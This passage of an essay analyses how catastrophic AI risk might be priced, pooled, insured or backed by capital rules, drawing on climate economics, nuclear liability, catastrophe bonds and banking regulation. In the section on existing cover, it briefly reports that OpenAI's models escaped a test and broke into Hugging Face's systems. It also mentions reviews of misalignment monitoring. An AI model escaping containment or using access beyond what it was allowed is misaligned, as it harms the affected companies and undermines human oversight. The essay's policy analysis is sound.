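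Expected shortfall averages the five largest losses in 1,000, so it does include the catastrophe. If there is a 0.4% chance of losing $5tn, expected shortfall is at least 0.4/0.5 × $5tn = $4tn. But it is only as reliable as the estimated probability, and if that were 0.04%, expected shortfall would be about $400bn.

### A premium of $2bn or $200bn

The fair premium for a loss is its average cost, p·L, before the insurer adds its expenses and profit. For a 0.4% annual chance of losing $5tn, that is $20bn a year. The next table shows how the results change if the true chance is ten times lower or higher. The last column uses the earlier spending model with k = 0.5 per $bn. It assumes that the developer takes the whole loss into account and would face the stated chance if it spent nothing on safety.

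| Yearly chance | Fair premium | Premium as a share of Anthropic's revenue | Best safety budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | $2bn | 3% | $0 |
| 0.4% | $20bn | 29% | $4.6bn |
| 4% | $200bn | 294% | $9.2bn |

The premium is much more sensitive to the probability than the safety budget is. Each tenfold increase in the probability multiplies the premium by ten but adds only $4.6bn to the budget. If a developer knew k, it might therefore be able to set a sensible budget using evidence far too weak for an insurer to quote a price.

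An insurer that thought the three chances equally likely would charge the average of their premiums, $74bn, and 90% of that would come from the 4% case. Twenty-five company-years without a catastrophic loss would lower the premium only to about $41bn, because a record that clean would occur 36% of the time even if the chance were 4% a year. The developer's best single budget, before allowing for that record, would be $7.2bn.

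### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In these examples, most of the average comes from the worst case that the data can't rule out. The economist Martin Weitzman proved in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that this worst case can make the average infinite, a result known as the dismal theorem.

1. An extra dollar is worth more to people who have less. If consumption falls to a fraction C of today's level, an extra dollar is worth C^(−η) times as much as now, where η measures how strongly people dislike risk. With η = 2, a dollar is worth four times as much when consumption has halved.
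2. To find what people should give up today for one more guaranteed dollar in the future, take the average of C^(−η) over all possible futures. (This leaves out ordinary discounting for time.)
3. Write C as e^Y. If Y follows a normal distribution with a known mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average is exp(−ημ + ½η²σ²), which is finite.
4. Nobody knows σ, though, and people have to infer it from limited data. Allowing for that uncertainty turns the normal distribution into a Student's t-distribution, in which extreme outcomes are much more common. Its probabilities shrink only as a power of Y.
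5. As Y falls, the value of a dollar grows exponentially, which is faster than any power shrinks. The average is therefore infinite, and it stays infinite with any finite amount of data.

A simpler example shows the race between the two. Take η = 2 and three possible disasters, and multiply the value of an extra dollar in each by the disaster's probability:

| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra dollar | Contribution if probabilities fall slowly | Contribution if they fall fast |
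|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 100 | 1 in 1,000: 0.1 | 1 in 1,000: 0.1 |
| 1/100 | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000: 1 | 1 in 1 million: 0.01 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 million | 1 in 100,000: 10 | 1 in 1 billion: 0.001 |

If the table continued, the slow column would add up to infinity and the fast one to about 0.11. Weitzman set a minimum level of consumption, linked to the value people place on survival, rather than conclude that society should spend everything it has on preventing disasters. The answer then depended heavily on that minimum.

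William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only if extreme outcomes are common enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. A heavy tail alone is not sufficient. For example, with η = 0.5 instead of 2, even the slow column has a finite total of less than 0.005. The total is also finite if society puts any upper limit on how much a dollar can be worth.

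Nordhaus's conditions probably fail for an insurance premium, because a financial loss cannot exceed everything that people own. The theorem also fits extinction badly, since a dollar set aside for a world without people is worth nothing. The relevant quantity for extinction is the value of preventing it, which is finite if society places a finite value on its own survival. So the theorem does not justify an unlimited safety budget. But Weitzman's practical difficulty remains, because each further row in the slow column makes the total about ten times larger, and we cannot determine from data where the table should stop.

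### Building the estimate from parts

Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of a rare accident from the chances of the smaller failures that would lead to it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, because the attacker has to complete them all.

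Small changes compound in such a model. If 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed and each success does $2m of damage, the average loss is $100m a year. If AI raised each of these four numbers by half, the average loss would be $506m a year.

The team took its starting values, for attacks with little or no AI, from threat reports and past cases. To estimate how much AI would change these values for ransomware attacks on smaller companies, it asked nine cybersecurity specialists (it had approached 43) what attackers could do with an AI system able to complete particular benchmark tasks. The specialists gave a best guess and the lowest and highest plausible values, discussed their reasons and then revised their answers. To cover all nine models, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible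 values. A computer then drew repeatedly from these estimates to produce a distribution of yearly losses.

In seven of the nine models, the best AI of October 2025 raised the average loss, with the largest increase for phishing. In the other two the average fell, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those in the starting data. The human specialists expected much larger increases than the simulated ones, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups nearly agreed about probabilities, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower.

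The method of averaging also matters. For a quantity with no natural maximum, the team fitted a curve with lower limit a, most likely value m and upper limit b, whose mean is

(a + 4m + b) / 6

If the most likely damage is $10m and the limits are $1m and $1bn, the mean is $174m. Raising the upper limit to $2bn lifts the mean to $340m, even though the most likely damage stays the same. The specialists' distributions had heavier tails when they had to imagine more capable AI.

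Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet, but their method could still help developers estimate risk. Most developers' current policies require extra precautions once a model reaches a set level of dangerous capability. Nobody measures the risk itself, so nobody can tell how much the precautions reduce it (k in the spending model). With a model of the attack, an analyst could at least estimate how much a filter would save by deterring a tenth of the attackers.

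That works best where attacks were common before AI. There is no such baseline for an AI system that takes control away from people. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that risk modelling for the most advanced systems is at an early stage, and that the limits of expert judgement where data are sparse have not been studied enough.

### Asking experts for the whole probability

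Experts can also estimate the probability of a catastrophe directly. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. The experts answered anonymously and could revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carried on as usual. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100bn of damage. With practical precautions, the experts still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

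The experts rated AI systems with dangerous capabilities as one of the two most severe risks, and on average put the chance of a catastrophe from them at 21.5%. Spread evenly over five years, that is about 4.7% a year for the world as a whole. An insurer could not set a premium from this figure alone, because the survey, like value-at-risk, gives the chance of crossing a threshold but not the average loss beyond it. The fair premium for the whole industry would be $4.7bn a year if every such catastrophe cost $100bn, and $236bn if every one cost $5tn.

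Nobody can simply add the risks up either, because some certainly overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon, for example, fits at least two of the categories. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, at least one catastrophe would be 85% likely by late 2030. If they were all different descriptions of the same few disasters, the chance could be close to 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. The 95% interval around the 21.5%, from 16.9% to 26.4%, therefore shows how precisely they measured the experts' average belief, and the true risk could lie well outside it.

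### Pricing imaginary disasters

Terrorism also seemed impossible to insure after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the United States responded with a federal programme that shares extreme losses with insurers. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes copying one part of that programme for AI, an annual exercise called the data call. The Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail, and insurers work out what it would cost. Almost all insurers in the market have had to take part since 2017.

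In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and, at about the same time, attack a large cloud provider with malware. The Treasury gives insurers the coordinates of the crash, the kinds of buildings affected and an assumption about how soon the cloud service recovers. Insurers then estimate the property damage, economic losses and disability claims, and divide the cost between themselves and the government. The total in one earlier exercise, an attack on nuclear power plants, was more than $240bn. The whole terrorism programme costs the government $4–7m a year to run.

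An AI version would be cheap and could begin at once. Carpenter and colleagues expect it to help people find countermeasures even if the estimates are poor, because making them requires thinking through how each disaster would unfold. It would also give developers and insurers a common set of figures for L.

It would not give them p, because the Treasury specifies the attack and insurers never have to estimate how likely it is. The fair premium depends on that probability. For a $240bn loss, it is $24m at one chance in 10,000 and $2.4bn at one in 100. Insurers also count mainly what they and the government would pay under existing policies, which leaves out uninsured harm. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that AI disasters might be far larger than the terrorist attacks and might trigger one another. They also think that underwriters' habits would play down the least plausible catastrophes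 and so calm exaggerated fears. That is useful if the fears are exaggerated, but in a heavy-tailed distribution the least plausible outcomes can make up most of the average loss.

### Paying experts to be honest

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes a way to estimate the missing probability and charge developers for the risk. Every developer that trains a model above a certain size would have to join a government scheme and pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate the harm from various disasters, and experts, including the developers, would estimate the probabilities in a regular survey. If the experts put the chance of a $5tn disaster from one run at 0.4%, a fee equal to the average loss would be $20bn. Nuclear operators in the United States have also paid fees for government cover, but the fees depended only on a plant's maximum power,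 so running the plant more carefully did not reduce them.

The difficulty is getting honest answers about an event that may never happen. Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that the behavioural economist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how common every answer will be. The reward for an answer is

ln(actual share / predicted share)

where the predicted share is a geometric average of everyone's predictions. Suppose that 40% of experts choose "1 in 100" although the group predicted 25%. Each of them scores ln(1.6), or 0.47. If 30% choose "1 in 1,000" and the group predicted 50%, each of those experts scores −0.51. (A second score rewards good predictions.) The method relies on the tendency of people who hold a view to think it more common than others do. An expert who believes "1 in 100" should therefore expect the rest of the group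 to underestimate its popularity, and does best by giving that answer.

The method can score experts without waiting for a disaster, so it suits rare events. But it rewards honesty, and honest experts can make the same mistake. An expert also benefits from being honest only if they expect most of the others to be honest, which is why Trout wants independent experts to greatly outnumber developers.

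Developers have a strong reason to understate the risk. A developer that could lower the estimate from 0.4% to 0.36% would save $2bn, so the reward for honesty would have to be enormous. Trout proposes instead to set each developer's fee without using that developer's own answer. The developer then gains nothing by understating the risk from its own models, but it could gain by exaggerating the risk from its rivals' models. Trout would also fine developers for collusion and reward whistleblowers.

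The fees could pay for safety research that all developers need. Trout suggests a matching formula under which a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If five developers give $1m each, the project receives $25m, including $20m from the government. If one developer gives $5m alone, the government adds nothing. The formula favours research that several developers find useful, which each would otherwise leave to the others.

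### Checking a developer's own estimate

No government runs such a survey, so the most detailed estimates come from the developers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Words like these are hard to price because they cover a wide range of probabilities. On the scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, "very unlikely" means any chance up to 10%, which would cover all three probabilities behind the premiums of $2bn, $20bn and $200bn.

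METR, the evaluator that studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, also reviewed the February 2026 edition of these risk reports. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had based the claim mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

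The August edition did somewhat better. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal it if the risk were higher. Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

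This was a fairly light review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought that the mid-July models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. More access did not remove the need for judgement, since METR found in its companion study of Anthropic's research that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations.

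An outside reviewer can therefore find weak arguments and missing evidence, and can say whether "low" seems reasonable. But none of METR's conclusions would help an insurer choose between 0.04% and 0.4%. METR also agreed with Anthropic in October mainly because it judged the models' capabilities to be limited, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. A more capable model would therefore need a new estimate, even if Anthropic's safety work had not changed.

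## Can the loss be pooled, insured or sold to investors?

Insurers have often covered risks that they could price only roughly, by spreading them over many customers or passing the largest losses on to someone with more money. Insurers, lawyers and policy researchers have proposed ways to do both for AI. Such an arrangement could pay for a loss of several trillion dollars or make developers more careful beforehand, but it might do only one of these.

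### Why pooling works

Suppose that n developers face losses with the same average and the same standard deviation σ, and agree to split all losses equally. Each then pays the average of the n losses. If every pair of losses has a correlation of ρ, the variance of that average is

(1/n²)·[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = σ²·[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

As more members join, the second term in the final bracket shrinks towards zero, but the first stays the same. The table gives the standard deviation of one member's share, as a percentage of what it would face alone:

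| Members | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% | 77% |
| 100 | 10% | 46% | 71% |
| No limit | 0% | 45% | 71% |

Pooling makes each member's loss less variable but doesn't lower the average loss. If the correlation between members' losses is 0.5, a pool of five achieves most of the reduction in variability that a pool of any size could.

The same arithmetic applies to an insurer's customers. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $10m. Claims average $100m a year. If the losses are independent, claims exceed $190m in fewer than one year in 200. If instead all the businesses rely on one AI model and only a defect in that model can cause the loss, the average is still $100m, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10bn in the other.

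### What makes AI losses arrive together

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) supply more than 80% of the models that other businesses build on. Three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing that AI agents run on. A fault at any of these suppliers, or a court ruling that widened liability for AI, could hit thousands of policyholders at once. The report's lead author is Cristian Trout of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance. Other contributors to the report include insurers, academics and researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI.

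Developers in a pool would have different customers but share some weaknesses. They train their models in similar ways, so an alignment method that fails on one model may fail on others too. Some techniques for getting past a model's safeguards work on many models. Attackers could also poison training data that several developers use, or exploit a flaw in the software that connects most AI agents to other programs. Trout and colleagues point out that attacks this broad have occurred only in researchers' demonstrations, and that none has caused a major loss.

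Some industry practices reduce the correlation. Many businesses keep a second supplier's model ready in case the first fails, and developers replace or repair their models every few months. But nobody has measured ρ, and many years without a catastrophe would provide little evidence about whether catastrophes would occur together.

### When pooling makes things worse

Pooling can fail even for independent losses if they are heavy-tailed. Suppose again that the chance of a loss above any size x is proportional to x^(−a). A very large total for the pool then nearly always comes from one member's disaster. For each member's share to exceed x, that disaster must exceed nx, and it could happen to any of the n members:

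P(share > x) ≈ n·P(loss > nx) = n^(1 − a)·P(loss > x)

With five members, pooling makes an extreme share 38% less likely if a is 1.3 and 62% more likely if a is 0.7. It makes no difference if a is 1.

Real losses have an upper limit, so pooling helps if enough members join. But in 2009 the economists Rustam Ibragimov, Dwight Jaffee and Johan Walden showed that insurers whose owners have limited liability may each rationally stay out of a pool that would work if everyone joined. They called this a nondiversification trap.

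Suppose that each insurer has $20bn of capital and covers one risk, with a 1% yearly chance of a $500bn loss. The risks are independent, and the insurers in a pool put all their capital behind one another:

| Insurers in the pool | Losses it can pay in full | Yearly chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 24 | 0 | 21.4% |
| 25 | 1 | 2.6% |
| 50 | 2 | 1.4% |
| 75 | 3 | 0.7% |

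An insurer that joins four others becomes almost five times as likely to fail, because any member's disaster uses up everyone's capital. Joining makes it safer only once the pool has 75 members. Victims would still prefer the five-member pool, because it has $100bn to compensate them instead of $20bn. Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden therefore saw a possible role for a central body that gets insurers to join together. But AI has only about five frontier developers, so a pool limited to them would fall far short of 75 members.

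### What insurers cover now

Insurers are mostly pulling back. In 2026 more than 60 American property and casualty insurers applied to exclude AI from their policies, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026). Most used three standard exclusions that became available in January. The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a broader one, covering "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant might lose its cover merely because the plaintiff mentioned AI. Not every insurer that applies for an exclusion will use it; AIG, for example, has no current plans to. But a lawyer interviewed for Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) described "a major shift in the insurance industry's treatment of AI-related risks".

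Allen reproduces an industry analysis that compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight common types of business policy. Of the 112 combinations, insurers offered full cover for 13, limited cover for 9 and none for 90. Injuries and physical damage mostly remain covered. Specialist insurers also sell policies written for AI, but these pay at most $25–50m per customer.

The developers can buy a little more cover. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300m, or 0.006% of a $5tn loss. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. A captive can organise a company's savings, but it doesn't share the company's risk with others unless it buys cover from someone else. Developers also pass risk on to their customers. For most kinds of harm, OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to what that customer paid in the previous twelve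 months.

Older policies may cover AI losses without mentioning them. Trout and colleagues put more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in this category, and nobody has priced it. Whether such a policy pays may depend on how it defines its terms. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Security chiefs were then advised to check how their policies defined a "user", because a definition limited to employees and contractors might leave out an AI agent.

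The insurance-law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think that worries about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and Abraham and Sharkey expect a dedicated market to grow, as one did for cyberattacks. Allen replies that the cyber market took about twenty years to mature, and wants government to speed this up with shared incident data and licensed auditors, a proposal that Allen's sponsor, Fathom, developed. Abraham and Sharkey may well be right about everyday losses. But even Trout and colleagues, who think businesses could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030, expect private insurers to run out of capacity beyond the low tens of billions.

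### The nuclear model

In the 1950s American insurers would not fully cover nuclear reactors at any price that the utilities could pay. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which now divides the cost of an accident into three layers:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers, for premiums from each operator | about $500m |
| Second | All reactor operators, after the accident | about $13bn |
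| Third | The government | no set amount |

The second layer comes to roughly $130m for each of about a hundred reactors. The Act caps the operators' liability at the sum of the first two layers. Congress has promised to consider further compensation if claims exceed that cap, but it has not committed to an amount, and no American accident has yet led to claims that large.

The first two layers would cover about 0.3% of a $5tn loss. Insurance has a more encouraging effect on care. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how the nuclear insurers' pool sends specialist engineers to inspect plants. The operators also have a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, which requires them to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute inspects plants and spreads good practice. When a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer ignored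 warnings, the institute passed the warnings on to the utility's board and the federal regulator, which led to both executives' dismissal.

It is hard to know how much of this was due to insurance, because the operators also faced a regulator that could close their plants and, after Three Mile Island, a frightened public.

The spending model suggests that premium discounts would not achieve much by themselves. Suppose that a developer has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $5tn loss, that k is 0.5 per $bn as before, and that it buys $13.5bn of cover at a fair price. Its first dollar of safety spending lowers the premium by

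k·p0·13.5 = 0.5 × 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.07

or about seven cents. No developer would spend a dollar to save seven cents. An insurer would have to rely on inspections and on conditions that the developer must meet to keep its cover.

The second layer gives rivals a reason to watch one another. Allen describes an AI version with roughly $500m of private cover below an industry pool in the low tens of billions. Suppose the pool were $20bn and five developers shared it equally. Each would owe $4bn if a rival's disaster used up the pool. If each of its four rivals had a 1% chance of such a disaster each year, a developer would owe an average of $160m a year, enough to justify paying for serious inspections.

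### Would it work for AI?

Trout would apply the nuclear approach to events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The developer would be strictly liable, and nobody else could be sued, so insurers would know exactly whose risk they were covering. The law would cap liability and require insurance. This has the advantage of replacing the developer's estimate of the risk with an insurer's. The developers that move fastest may be those that most underestimate the danger, and a premium would charge them in advance based on a more sober estimate. In the earlier comparison, believing that the risk was a tenth of its true size cut the safety budget by $4.6bn, more than any other distortion.

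The $200bn cap is harder to defend. Trout argues that raising it far above that level would make developers scale back their activity but not take more care. But in the spending model, a developer liable for only $200bn of a $5tn loss would spend nothing on safety, while one with $965bn at stake would spend $3.15bn. Trout also holds that the cap should be well above what a developer could pay. A $200bn cap may have met that test in 2024, but Anthropic now has about $225bn to draw on.

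Cyber insurance gives another reason for doubt. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff concluded that it had largely failed to make companies more secure. Insurers competed on price, asked shallow questions about security and paid ransoms that helped to finance further attacks. Trout answers that insurers covering catastrophic AI risk would have to combine their capital, so they would not compete by lowering their standards. He adds that they could fund safety research without a competitor getting it free. This is a reasonable reply for the few frontier developers, but a monopoly insurer has its own reasons to do as little as it can. Trout suggests regulating premiums or letting a mutual insurer compete.

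Insurers also need to know what went wrong. A reactor accident happens at a known site. But when a criminal uses a model to find a software flaw and write the code to exploit it, the victim and the insurer may never learn that AI was involved, as the Institute for Law & AI points out.

Even after a visible disaster, the parties could spend years arguing over whether it qualified. Allen gives the example of NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to its $1.4bn claim, and settled only in January 2024. Allen wants any law that creates a federal backstop for AI to define in advance what counts as a catastrophe, how large it must be and who decides.

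### What the government's layer can do

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) also proposes three layers but uses the middle one differently. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, as under the nuclear model. But the industry's pool would cover recurring losses that fall short of catastrophe, and federal reinsurance (insurance for insurers) would cover the extreme ones. To qualify, developers would need to meet safety criteria, which the government could change as the technology changed.

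Only the federal layer could conceivably pay $5tn, about what the US government collects in a year. The payment would move the loss from the victims to taxpayers without reducing it. It could also make developers and their insurers less careful, since someone else would bear the worst outcomes. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the American terrorism programme has had this effect, and prefer the nuclear model because the industry's own money is lost first. Under Stetler's plan, much would depend on how strictly the government enforced the safety criteria. Trout's separate proposal for a government scheme is meant to address the same problem by charging each developer a fee based on its risk.

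A promise of federal money might also reduce the loss by limiting panic. The attacks of 11 September 2001 destroyed property worth about $42bn in today's money, but the total economic cost was nearer $150bn, mostly because people and businesses changed their behaviour out of fear. Insurers also withdrew cover for terrorism, which halted construction projects and grounded airlines until governments stepped in. Trout and colleagues think that an AI disaster with $100bn of direct damage could reduce economic output by several trillion dollars if insurers and investors pulled out in the same way. Their figure is speculative, but a backstop agreed beforehand could plausibly prevent some of that panic, which would make it a form of self-insurance in the terms used for safety spending.

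Governments could also ask for tighter security or access for inspectors in return. They could run classified tests of whether a model helps people build weapons, which no private evaluator could do, and give insurers summary results. But who pays is politically unsettled. In October 2026 the Trump administration backed legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, and Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expected conflict over who would bear the cost.

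### A mutual owned by the developers

In September 2026, Trout, Kvist and Dattani proposed in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* that frontier developers insure one another through a mutual. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pay for shared safety research. They argue that courts are slow and that most lawsuits end in a settlement instead of an expert investigation. All three work for AIUC, so they have a commercial interest in a larger market for AI insurance.

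Mutuals have a long record of preventing losses as well as paying for them. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist give the example of the fire mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick and helped improve firefighting equipment.

A mutual that only shared losses would discourage its members from spending on safety. The earlier developer with a 10% chance of a $50bn loss would spend $1.83bn a year on safety if it bore the whole loss itself. If five such developers split every loss equally, each would bear only $10bn of a loss it caused. With k at 0.5, its first dollar of safety spending would reduce its own expected losses by only 50 cents, so it would spend nothing. The mutual therefore has to set standards and check that members meet them, or charge careless members more.

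Shared research is where a mutual could help most. Suppose that all five developers can use anything that one of them discovers. Acting alone, none of them would raise the total spent on research above $1.83bn, because beyond that point a further dollar saves the developer that spends it less than a dollar. The mutual would count all five possible losses:

s* = ln(5 × k·p0·L) / k = ln(12.5) / 0.5 = $5.05bn

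That would cut each developer's chance of a loss to 0.8%, compared with 4% if they acted separately, at a cost of about $1bn each.

However, the members would be checking themselves. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a related objection to auditors whom developers choose and pay. It prefers insurers because they lose money if they misjudge the risk. A mutual's members would also lose money, but they might all prefer loose standards if strict ones slowed every member down, especially if outsiders would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe.

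The compensation a mutual could pay would be limited by what its members put in. If five developers contributed $20bn each, it could pay 2% of a $5tn loss. Trout and colleagues want the mutual to work with ordinary insurers and reinsurers for their expertise, but do not expect them to provide most of the money.

### Making rivals pay the excess

Under shared residual liability, the other frontier developers would cover what the responsible one cannot pay, which would draw on much more of developers' money. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* models the idea on the American associations through which insurers pay a failed insurer's customers. Riskier developers would pay a larger share, and a formula based on measures such as computing power and AI revenue could estimate the risk.

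Five developers each worth $965bn would together be worth $4.8tn, almost enough to cover a $5tn loss. They could not raise that much, because an AI disaster that large would lower their share prices. If their value halved, they would be worth $2.4tn. If each had about as much cash as Anthropic, they could pay $1.1tn quickly. Friedman's COVID-19 benchmark of $16tn is more than three times their combined value before any fall in share prices.

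Under this arrangement, a developer that causes a disaster would still lose at most its own $965bn, and in the model it would still spend $3.15bn on safety. The incentive to spend more would come from its rivals, which would have to pay the other $4,035bn. Raising the developer's safety budget to $6.44bn would cost $3.3bn and lower the rivals' average bill by $6.7bn, so they would gain even if they paid for all the extra work. Friedman therefore expects developers to monitor one another, share alignment techniques and perhaps set up a mutual of their own.

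It is less certain that developers would agree to such an arrangement. Each would have to let competitors see how it trains and tests its models, and competition law may restrict what rivals can agree. The formula could also discourage safety work. If it counted all computing power, a developer that ran more safety tests would owe a larger share, unless the rules exempted those tests. Sharing losses could also allow one careless developer to bankrupt several careful ones, including those best able to help afterwards.

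### Selling the risk to investors

Catastrophe bonds raise money from investors outside the AI industry. In the version Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil set out for AI Frontiers, investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets. The developer pays them a yearly return, called a coupon. If a specified disaster happens, some or all of the money goes towards the damage. Otherwise, investors get it back when the bond ends.

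The coupon depends on e, the share of their money that investors expect to lose each year, and on m, a multiple that compensates them for taking the risk:

coupon = e + m·e

Reti and Weil take e as 2% and m as 4 to 6, which gives a coupon of 10–14% a year. If five developers each paid $10m a year, the combined $50m would pay for about $350–500m of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3–5bn within years, which is at most 0.1% of a $5tn loss. Covering the whole loss at a 10% coupon would cost $500bn a year, about seven times Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue.

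The bonds are also meant to reward safety. An independent index would score each developer's precautions, and developers with better scores would pay lower coupons. At first the reward would be tiny. If each developer had $100m of cover, the difference between a 10% coupon and a 14% one would be $4m a year. With $1bn of cover each, it would be $40m. But to get a score, developers would have to submit to audits and publish measures of risk, which might do more than the discount to make them careful.

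The bond also needs a rule for when it pays out. It could pay after a court awards damages, which is accurate but slow. It could instead pay when a measurable event occurs, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a set amount of computing power, but someone would have to choose events that reliably indicate a catastrophe. Or it could pay once AI losses across the industry passed a threshold. That would avoid arguments over which developer was to blame, but it would give each developer less reason to be careful.

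Hurricane bonds appeal to investors partly because hurricanes rarely move the stock market. An AI catastrophe probably would, so investors in AI bonds would tend to lose money just as their shares fell. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could offset this by betting against technology shares. Trout and colleagues are more sceptical of AI catastrophe bonds. Investors know much less about the risk than developers do, and even in cyber insurance, catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover.

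Reti and Weil hope the bonds would at least reveal what investors think the risk is, and that a bond nobody would buy at a plausible price would be a warning. But these signals would be hard to interpret. A 12% coupon could mean an expected loss of 2% with a multiple of 5, or an expected loss of 4% with a multiple of 2. Investors might refuse to buy because they feared a catastrophe or did not understand the bond. The price would also leave out the risk of extinction, since investors would have no use for their money afterwards whether or not they had bought the bond.

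## Would capital rules like those for banks and insurers help?

A developer keeps whatever risk it cannot pass to insurers or investors. Regulators make banks and insurers hold capital against the risks they keep, and two proposals from 2026 would apply similar rules to AI developers. Chatwell, the former trader, would require developers to hold money, while Mehta would require them to test their models more and use them less freely.

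### How Basel III sets a bank's capital

Solvency II bases an insurer's capital on the value-at-risk of its whole balance sheet. The international standard for banks, Basel III, starts from individual assets. Central banks and regulators agreed it after the 2008 financial crisis. Each loan or investment has a risk weight, and a bank needs capital in proportion to the weighted total:

capital ≥ 8% × Σ w_i·A_i

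Here A_i is the amount in asset i and w_i is its risk weight. Suppose a bank has lent $100m to companies, at a weight of 100%, and $100m to homeowners, at a weight of 35%. Its risk-weighted assets are $135m, so it needs at least $10.8m of capital. If it had lent the whole $200m to companies, it would need $16m. Most of this capital is shareholders' money and past profits, which the bank can lend out rather than hold as cash.

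The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Risk-based capital requirements* adds a 2.5% buffer to the minimum capital requirement. A bank whose capital falls into this buffer can keep lending, but must retain at least 40% of its earnings instead of paying them out as dividends, share buybacks and bonuses. This proportion rises to 100% as the bank's capital gets closer to the minimum.

The requirement can also rise in booms. Banks' losses can be extremely large when a downturn follows a period of rapid lending, and those losses make the downturn worse. When national regulators think lending has grown too fast, they can require banks to hold extra capital of up to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. They release this buffer when the losses arrive, so that banks can use it to absorb them. Banks get up to a year's notice of an increase, while a cut takes effect at once.

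### Chatwell's buffer of money

Chatwell would set a developer's buffer as a share of its token revenue, which is what customers pay for the text that a model reads and writes. (Developers measure the text in tokens, or fragments of words.) The share depends on how capable the model is and how much of its behaviour anyone can verify. The last column applies each tier to Anthropic's third quarter:

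| Type of model | What outsiders can verify | Share of token revenue | Amount for the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow and specialised | More than 80% of outputs, by formal proof | 1–3% | $0.2–0.5bn |
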